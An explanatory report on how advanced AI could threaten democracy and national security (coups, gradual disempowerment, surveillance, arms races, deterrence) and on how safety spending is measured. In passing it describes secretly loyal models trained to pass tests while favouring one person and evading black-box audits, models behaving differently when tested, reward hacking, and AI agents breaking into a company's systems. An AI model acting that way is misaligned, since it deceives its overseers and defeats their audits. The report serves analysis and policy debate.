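# Risks of advanced AI to democracy and national security, and how much is invested in reducing them

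## What the comparison covers and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or near the best current level of ability, and their expected successors. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable systems. Many researchers, and many of the companies' own employees, think these systems could weaken democratic government and national security. Whether society spends enough on preventing this depends heavily on what one counts.

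### What is at risk

A democracy lets citizens choose and remove their rulers. This requires voters who can find out what is true and elections that count votes honestly. Between elections, it requires courts that can overrule a leader and a press that can expose one. It also requires officials and soldiers who can refuse unlawful orders. For example, a president who wants to cancel an election needs people to carry that out, and enough of them may refuse.

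National security means a state's ability to protect its people, territory and essential services from attack. It depends on armed forces, the computer networks that hospitals, banks and power grids use, and the health agencies that would have to contain an epidemic. Security and democracy sometimes conflict, for instance when a government cites an outside threat to justify spying on its opponents.

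AI could do harm by four main routes.

| Route | What happens | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People deliberately cause harm with an AI system, for example through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a covert campaign to sway voters | Both |
| Concentration of power | Political, military or economic power shifts to a few people, beyond the reach of elections, courts and other checks | Democracy |
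| Competition between states | Governments rush AI into their armed forces or fear a rival's lead, and war becomes more likely | National security |
| Loss of control | An AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it | Both |

The definition of loss of control is close to the one in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which presents the findings of a panel of 40 independent experts. The panel uses the term for cases where people cannot reliably steer, restrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. Neither definition requires the system to have human-like motives.

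The routes also affect each other. Competition between states can raise the chance of losing control of AI, because a government that fears falling behind may skip tests that would have caught a faulty system.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison between spending on safety and capability draws heavily on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper whose final version appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the neural networks behind current AI, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They warned of automated warfare, mass manipulation tailored to each target and pervasive surveillance, especially if a few powerful actors held the technology. The most extreme risk they listed was an irreversible loss of human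 control.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways people might lose control of AI. The first comes from how developers train AI systems. They use a reward signal, a score for good behaviour, which usually fails to capture everything they want. A system can therefore learn to score well without doing what its developers intended. The second can happen even when AI systems behave as intended. Once AI works faster and more cheaply than people, a company or an army that still pays humans to check its decisions may lose to one that has stopped checking. Bengio and colleagues thought competitors might therefore hand over important roles to AI step by step.

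The paper contrasts these dangers with an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. The estimate draws on a 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, and on an online almanac of research kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The paper argues that major technology companies and public funders should devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, a level it describes as comparable to funding for capabilities.

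The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one is a share of papers and the other a share of money, and a safety paper can cost far less to produce than a large model costs to train. The authors argued for the one-third in words rather than calculating it. They said that more computing power alone would not solve the safety problems, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They also acknowledged that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time. This makes any fixed target harder to defend, since money cannot produce a solution if the ideas are missing, but it is not a good reason to spend less on looking for them. Economists have since tried to derive the right amount from explicit models.

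Stuart Russell, a co-author, called the paper "a consensus paper by leading experts" in a University of Oxford press release (2024). The consensus was among the people who signed it; they did not poll their field. Russell also stressed that he and his co-authors wanted strict government regulation, not voluntary codes. The spending target was one of many proposals, including licences for exceptionally capable systems and a requirement that developers show their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

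The paper dates from an earlier stage of the technology and describes the AI of its day as having limited autonomy. By September 2026, the UN panel was studying a break-in at the company Hugging Face by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI had been evaluating. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that in July 2026 over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement warning that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

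Attention has moved from research budgets to compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how frontier companies allocate their compute.

### What counts as safety

Investment here means money, staff time or compute. Safety investment goes to assessing or reducing harm from AI, while capability investment goes to making AI systems more capable or building the capacity to train and run them. The safety share is safety investment divided by a total, such as all research compute at one company, and it means little unless that total is stated.

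In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a company's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods, safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm, and the remaining compute serves customers. Much work fits two of these categories. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may prevent accidents, and it also makes a better product. Gan accepts that legitimate safety research can advance capability and that outsiders find the two hard to tell apart.

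Proposals to limit capability research have had to address what counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and they concede that a precise definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also deliberately favor a broad definition. They worry that companies would relabel their work to escape a limit, so they would rather count some harmless projects as capability work than miss a real advance. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids the classification problem. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute, which would give them little reason to hide commercially valuable research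 there.

Dean and Larsen were designing limits on AI development, and their rules will tend to produce a lower safety share than a company's own labels would. Bengio and colleagues used a much wider category, which included honesty, robustness in new situations, research on the inner workings of models, bias reduction, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against misuse. A company could meet the one-third demand using that category and still fall well short of it under Dean and Larsen's rules.

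Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with an imaginary company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for other research and another 4 per cent for safeguard classifiers, programs that check customers' requests for misuse. If all the other research is safety research, the safety share is 4 per cent of total compute, or about 6 per cent of research compute. If the classifiers also count as safety, the share rises to 8 per cent of total compute.

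Compute is also only one of the three things to count. Anthropic has cautioned that safety's share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, ten people studying why a model gives deceptive answers may cost a lot in salaries while using very little compute.

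### The same budget over different totals

Take an invented company that spends $200 million on safety in one year, salaries and compute together.

| Total | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $4 billion | 5% |
| All company spending | $10 billion | 2% |
| Spending on new data centres | $40 billion | 0.5% |

The safety work is the same in every row, so a press officer could truthfully quote the top one and a critic the bottom one. The one-third demand applies to research spending. To meet it, this company would have to raise its safety budget to about $1.3 billion, which is nearly seven times its current level but only 13 per cent of all company spending.

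The invented totals are realistic in size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion. That includes $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch based these estimates on press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. The $4.1 billion excludes researchers' pay, so calling it "research spending" can mislead.

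Safety spending can be compared with a company's research spending to show how the company divides its scientific effort, or with its total spending to show how large safety is relative to the whole business, including the part that only answers customers' requests.

Spending on data centres (the buildings full of chips that run AI) indicates the scale of the AI boom, but it is a poor measure of frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Data centres are also paid for mostly up front and then used for years, while a safety budget covers one year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the invented company spreads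 its $40 billion over five years, the bottom row of the table rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent.

National totals are larger still. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, records $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Dividing one company's $200 million by that total, which gives 0.07 per cent, is not useful because it compares one company's safety work with everyone's investment.

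Fast growth also makes the safety share of spending harder to interpret. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's total spending quadruples in a year, its safety share falls even if it triples its safety budget. The lower share would be accurate, but whether it signals neglect depends on how fast the need for safety work grows, which the share does not measure.

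### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the dangers comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. The simplest is an argument that sets out the steps by which AI could, for example, help a leader ignore a court. A good argument shows which steps the outcome depends on and where a safeguard might prevent it, but not how likely the outcome is.

Experiments can show whether AI causes an effect. Researchers might randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot or read a leaflet and then compare their opinions, or give one group of novices an AI system and another only a search engine. The second design measures uplift, the ability a person gains beyond what their existing tools provide. The same effect may not occur outside the experiment, where voters hear from rival campaigns and a would-be attacker needs materials as well as instructions.

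An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. A worrying result therefore deserves more weight than a reassuring one, although demonstrating a dangerous ability in a test is not the same as causing harm in the world.

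Observation measures harms that have already happened, but it lacks a comparison because nobody can rerun an election without AI. Counts of incidents also depend on who reports them. Stanford HAI found 362 documented AI incidents in its latest yearly count, up from 233 in 2024, but AI use spread quickly over the same period and press attention probably grew too. The rise in reports is real, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous any one system is. It is also easy to read too much or too little into a single incident. The UN panel tried to avoid both errors by separating what the Hugging Face break-in showed from what might follow in more capable systems. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

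A survey of AI researchers can show that many of them take a danger seriously and how widely they disagree. But forecasts of something that has never happened are still opinions, and the researchers who worry most may be the most likely to respond.

Economic models turn such opinions into sums of money or shares of compute. Gan's model, for example, assumes a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI if development runs at full speed, and Gan repeats the calculation with 25 per cent. Gan takes the higher figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the danger. A model used this way helps identify which assumptions most affect the result, but it cannot provide the starting probability.

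Records of papers, staff, money and compute measure effort, but imperfectly. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the companies by sorting the titles of their publications, but it takes Google DeepMind's titles from an index of papers and OpenAI's and Anthropic's from posts on their websites. Companies choose what to post on their websites, so part of the difference between them may reflect publicity rather than research.

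## Arguments that AI could concentrate political power

The case that AI could concentrate political power rests mainly on argument, because researchers can't stage a coup as an experiment. Proponents argue that leaders could seize power using AI systems in place of soldiers and officials, that citizens could slowly lose influence as governments stop needing them, and that surveillance could become cheap enough to cover a whole population.

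### Replacing the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case about coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many helpers, such as soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep the state running.
2. Those helpers can refuse, and the prospect of refusal deters or defeats many attempts.
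3. Advanced AI could do enough of their work that refusal no longer stops the attempt.
4. The AI systems would obey the person seizing power.
5. Nobody else could reverse the result.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated influence does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. An argument for that outcome also has to explain why the available means of correction fail, a premise that is easy to leave out.

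History supports the first two premises, with exceptions. Refusing orders works when enough people refuse at about the same time. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours, and a commander later testified to not carrying out an order to drag them out. In Beijing in 1989 General Xu Qinxian also refused to lead troops against protesters, but other units obeyed and the government survived.

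The AI systems of late 2026 can do only part of the work this argument assumes. They are far better at desk work, such as analysing messages or writing software, than at physical tasks such as holding a building. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup does not require replacing a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces did not intervene, so a modest number of armed robots might be enough.

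Davidson and colleagues describe three mechanisms that could lead AI systems to help someone seize power. In the simplest, a head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems that follow that one person's orders. Human employees have consciences, careers and families, and a leader has to keep enough of them content. A leader with an AI workforce would not face this limit unless the developers gave the systems rules that outrank the leader's orders.

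A model could also be secretly loyal to one person. Someone who controls its training, such as a senior employee of a frontier company, could train it to behave normally in tests but favour that person once an army or ministry deploys it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models of this kind. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured, while checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples. Such checks are a useful safeguard only if outsiders have access to the data, and the people best placed to plant a loyalty may also control that access.

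Exclusive access to AI could concentrate power even if the AI has no unusual loyalty to anyone. A small group inside a company or government might be the only people able to use the strongest system for hacking, strategic planning, persuasion or weapons design. Davidson and colleagues worry that such a group's lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, because a company slightly ahead could use its better models to get further ahead.

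The coup argument would be stronger if a government contract gave one official the final say over AI agents in the police or army, with no rule that put the law first, or if someone discovered a secret loyalty in a system already in use. It would be weaker if auditors could reliably detect planted loyalties without the developer's help. It would also be weaker, but only somewhat, if government AI systems refused clearly unlawful orders from the top in outside tests, because whoever controls a system can retrain it after the test.

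### A coup scenario and the safeguards against it

The invented scenario below is about a president in an established democracy who is near the end of a final term and does not want to leave office.

| Step | What happens | Safeguard that would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The president persuades the legislature to buy AI agents for the police, the army and the tax office from a single supplier | Legislators who insist on several independent suppliers |
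| 2 | The president's staff write instructions under which orders from the president's office outrank the law | Outside auditors who read the instructions, and a supplier that enforces its own rules against such use |
| 3 | Ministries stop replacing staff who leave, until the agents can run payroll, police dispatch and a fleet of armed drones | Commanders and unions who defend a minimum number of human staff |
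| 4 | The agents search officials' messages for likely opponents, and the president moves those people to harmless posts | Judges who demand warrants, and reporters who notice the pattern |
| 5 | The president cancels the election, and drones surround parliament | Agents that refuse unlawful orders, or a second authority that can switch them off |
| 6 | Citizens go on strike, but most public services and much of the economy keep running | Workers whose absence still does damage |

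A secret loyalty would change step 2, because it would be in the model itself and the auditors could read every instruction without finding anything wrong. Exclusive access would matter most at step 4, if the president's staff had a much better system for finding opponents than the opponents had for protecting themselves.

If six safeguards each had a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail less than once in a thousand cases. But the failures may not be independent, because the president may appoint the auditors, promote the commanders and choose some of the judges. If the first safeguard had a 30 per cent chance of failing, and each later one had an 80 per cent chance once those before it had failed, the chance of all six failing would be about 10 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they show how much more likely total failure becomes when one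 person can weaken several safeguards at once. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, partly for this reason.

### Small groups with large workforces

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark suggest that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with existing models, because each employee will sit on top of "a pyramid of agents". If AI continues to make organisations more efficient, they write, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They name authoritarian surveillance of whole populations as one harmful use of this ability.

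This matters politically because secrets are hard to keep in large organisations. If every employee knows about a plan and each has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, exposure is almost certain with 10,000 employees, but the chance is under 10 per cent with 100. Real conspirators tell only the people they need, so this overstates the risk of exposure in the larger organisation, but a leader who needs fewer people still has fewer to tell.

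Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from its own engineers, who are unusually well placed to benefit from AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Checking the code also became a bottleneck. A small group trying to run a government with AI would face the same problem, and would have to either wait for people to check the work or rely on unchecked work.

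Anthropic sells Claude, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) mentions that critics had accused the company of fear-based marketing over an earlier model. A better test would be whether organisations outside the AI industry start doing the same work with a small fraction of their former staff.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could lose power even if every leader obeyed the constitution. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes the unnamed head of an AI company as saying that democracy's balance of power depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this worry into a full argument.

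Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. If AI takes over the work, this dependence ends, and deliberate control also weakens because people have less to bargain with. In the end, people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned it.

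Taxes tie a state to its citizens. Workers' pay has made up around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens. A government funded mostly by taxes on wages loses a lot of revenue in a general strike. If it is funded mostly by companies that run AI, the same strike costs it much less, and it has less reason to pay for schools. States also depend on citizens to serve as police and soldiers, and a government cannot badly mistreat the population it recruits them from. Kulveit and colleagues describe the law as a third tie. Officials and judges now apply rules with some discretion, but if AI systems draft and interpret most rules, the law could become too complicated for people to use without AI.

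Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, whose governments live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because every oil state, including Norway, still needs people to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so none of them shows what would happen if a government no longer needed human workers.

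Pensioners are another partial test of whether political power depends on work. They do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and many governments protect their pensions, so political power does not depend only on current labour. But working people expect to retire one day, which gives them a reason to defend the pension system. That support might disappear if almost nobody worked.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income could keep people well off, but they think it would make citizens even more dependent on the state while the state depended less on them. They also argue that governments, markets and culture may not keep each other in check, because influence between them can do harm as well as good, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both public policy and public attitudes.

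*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption may be wrong because people would still have influence in the early stages. For example, voters who lost their jobs might elect a government that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between states to make such restrictions hard to sustain, but this is a political prediction that does not follow from what AI can do.

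They propose detecting the process by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These measures would test the economic half of the argument. Supporting the political half would require evidence that governments become less responsive to voters as they rely less on workers' taxes. If governments stayed just as responsive after a large fall in labour's share of income, the argument would be much weaker.

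So far the economic signs are weak. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson, who found average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Kulveit and colleagues could still be right, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation. This also makes their argument hard to test early, since rising wages are consistent with it being either right or wrong.

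### The cost of watching everyone

A government that wants to watch its population has to collect information, analyze it and act on it. Phones, cameras and payment records had made collection easy before current AI existed. AI saves much of the time people spend on analysis, which involves listening, reading, matching names and deciding who deserves attention, but the government still needs police officers to act on the results.

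The cost of analysis used to seriously limit state surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, not counting informants, in a country of about 16 million people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) acknowledges that state surveillance predates AI but describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed to sustain it at scale.

A government that wanted to spend ten minutes a day reading the messages of each of 10 million people would need about 208,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. AI might do this work for much less money. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) compares the cost of human and AI reviews of scientists' requests to use large research facilities. One human review cost about $55, while a language model could compare two proposals for less than half a cent. For batches of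 30 to 70 proposals, human review cost 346 to 823 times as much as AI review. If the lower ratio applied to surveillance, AI could do the work of the 208,000 analysts for the cost of about 600. Surveillance is a different task and the true ratio could be far from this one, but even a much smaller saving would make the project affordable for many states.

Analysis on this scale also produces many mistakes. A system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those 10 million people each day would generate 100,000 false leads daily, far more than most police forces could investigate. This is a serious obstacle for a government trying to catch a few conspirators, but less so for one that mainly wants people to be afraid of speaking freely.

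AI may also reduce the expertise needed to build surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT gave usable guidance in response to 33 of 55 direct requests. The topics included methods for profiling individuals and code for monitoring them, and ChatGPT also produced a design for recognising faces across 500 live camera feeds. These answers are not working systems. They may help a small agency or a private employer more than a state, since a state that can afford 500 cameras can probably hire an engineer.

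Some governments already use AI for surveillance, but that alone does not show that they can now watch many more people with the same staff. Better evidence would be an agency that closely monitored many times more people without hiring more analysts, or police who regularly stopped protests before they began. The argument would look weaker if agencies still followed only a few people because investigators could not keep up with the leads. The law could also replace some of the protection that high costs used to give, for instance if courts required a warrant before the state analysed people's data by computer, as well as before it collected the data.

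### Slow adoption, rival developers and help for citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known reason to doubt that AI will transform politics quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because companies had to redesign factories around them. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a follow-up in their newsletter of the same name, they argue that harm comes when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives institutions many chances to step in. They expect this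 to hold even if AI learns to improve itself.

The objection is strong against scenarios that need AI throughout a large bureaucracy, as step 3 of the invented coup does, but weaker against those in which a small group has exclusive access to a powerful hacking system. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their 2026 essay that someone who wants to cause harm need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their original essay also excluded military AI, so it does not show how fast an army might replace its soldiers with AI.

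Some organisations have also changed much faster than factories did. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025 and over 80 per cent by May 2026. Adoption is easiest at an AI company and would probably take much longer at a tax office. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) offers a different reply, that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. It would give citizens more time to respond, but this helps only if they notice the problem and can agree on what to do.

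Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents and favour spreading power more widely. They also warn that licensing AI models could permanently expand government control over what people may build and publish. This warning poses a problem for anyone who wants the state to prevent an AI-enabled coup, because the state's leaders may be the ones attempting it. A good test of their view would be how long ministries or armies take to hand decisions to AI after a new ability appears. If that time shrank from decades to a year or two, they would lose their main reason for calm.

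Competition among AI developers could also keep any one group from getting too far ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. If that remains true, exclusive access will give its owner only a brief advantage, and a government's critics will have tools almost as good as its own. But a few months might be enough for a coup, and competing companies can all sell to the same president. A citizen with an excellent model still lacks the state's data, police and weapons. Wide access also makes powerful abilities harder to monitor, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither wide nor concentrated access as automatically safe. Exclusive access would become more worrying if the gap between companies' internal models and public ones grew.

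AI could also make citizens and courts more powerful. A tenant could get competent legal advice for almost nothing, a reporter could search a million leaked documents, and a court could clear its backlog. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that states run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Human discretion also has risks, since people carried out every past coup. AI systems that reliably put the law above their commander might be harder to recruit for a coup than soldiers are.

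Whether AI concentrates political power depends largely on who controls the systems. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens could receive excellent services while losing any real say over them, and that officials might need still more AI to check what the AI was doing. There would be more reason for optimism if people with AI help won more cases against the state, and if judges who used AI ruled against the government as readily as before. Faster judgments alone would not be enough, because courts can become faster while losing their independence.

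## Arguments that AI could make conflict between states more likely

A government that fears a rival's AI could rush its own systems into use, sabotage the rival's project, or strike early because it expects its defences to get worse. No war has yet started over AI, so the argument that these fears make conflict more likely relies mainly on mathematical models and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

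### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team, which could be a company or a country, has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

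Teams also feel some hostility, or "enmity", towards each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. A team does not care who wins at an enmity of 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster at an enmity of 1.

Suppose team A has a skill of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If both choose complete safety, A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.5, so A wins safely, an outcome B values at 0. But if B cuts its safety to 0.69, its score rises to −0.19 and it wins, with a 69 per cent chance of success. A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.98, and the cutting continues until A's safety reaches 0.3. A then wins with a score of 0.5 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because B could match that score only by dropping every precaution and guaranteeing a disaster.

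With less enmity, B gives up sooner. At enmity 0.5, B values A's success at 0.5. Once A's safety has fallen to 0.6, losing has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for B. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would have an expected value slightly below 0.3. In general, the leader's safety equals the skill gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Skill gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
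|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take fewer risks when nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If skill varies randomly between 0 and some upper limit, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the cut divided by that limit. The difference in value between winning and losing is the team's safety level times enmity. The cut adds to the risk of disaster only if the team wins, which has a 1 in *n* chance with *n* teams. These effects balance when safety equals the limit divided by the product of enmity and *n*. With two teams, enmity 1 and a limit of 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the teams can see each other's skill, the average chance rises to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety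 a lot. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent when skill is unknown and averages 83 per cent when teams can see it.

The result assumes that the winner does not share the gains, that precautions always slow a team down, that the teams cannot make a binding agreement, and that skill matters little enough for cutting safety to change who wins. If the upper limit on skill were 2 instead of 1, two teams that did not know their skill would both choose complete safety, even at enmity 1. The level of enmity matters just as much, because a government that expects a disaster to destroy it, but a rival's success only to weaken it, has much less reason to cut safety.

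Newer models make different assumptions about how rivals respond to danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the safe level of capability rises steadily, and that a firm that exceeds it risks a disaster that would end both its own profits and its rival's. In one pattern of play the paper describes, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are slightly above the safe level but race if they are far above it. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain rivals without a regulator, though it may no longer do so once they are far above the safe level.

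Concern for safety can also speed up a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an actor that trusts only its own safety work and speeds up to stop a less careful rival from finishing first. If two governments both think this way, each will race to stop the other.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could slow companies down. In Gan's model, companies race because the first to arrive gains a commercial prize and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research compute would stretch this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from an assumption by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition to match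 it, so the model does not show that companies will race this fast.

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less because its rivals slow only part of the way. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed because the accord sets no speed limit. A government could impose such a limit on its own companies, but no authority could impose one on both the United States and China.

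Real companies already behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with each other about how dangerous a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with new AI models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of this change.

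Cutting safety work could lead to war if armed forces then use untested systems. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before leaders can step in, much as trading accelerated in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry that a race would also encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find the idea attractive. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could expect to win a war.

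These outcomes still depend on political choices. Several governments have promised that humans will stay in charge of nuclear weapons, and a race does not force them to break that promise. Researchers can use simulated crises to test how AI systems behave under pressure, but not whether leaders would let those systems make the decisions.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A race also gives the side that is behind a reason to attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later restated the theory and answered its critics.

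"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust promises that it would hold back. But they could damage the project, because frontier training needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, and most companies have weak security. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes, and the threat would discourage any state from trying to dominate the others. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

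Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before the danger arrives, so it must judge how close its rival is. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 20 per cent chance of producing permanent dominance, which it counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage would stop the project but bring a loss of 15 from retaliation and the risk of war. The expected loss from waiting is 20, so sabotage looks better. Even if the 20 per cent estimate is accurate, four out of five such attacks would hit a project that would not have produced dominance. If better information lowered the estimate to 10 per cent, the government would wait.

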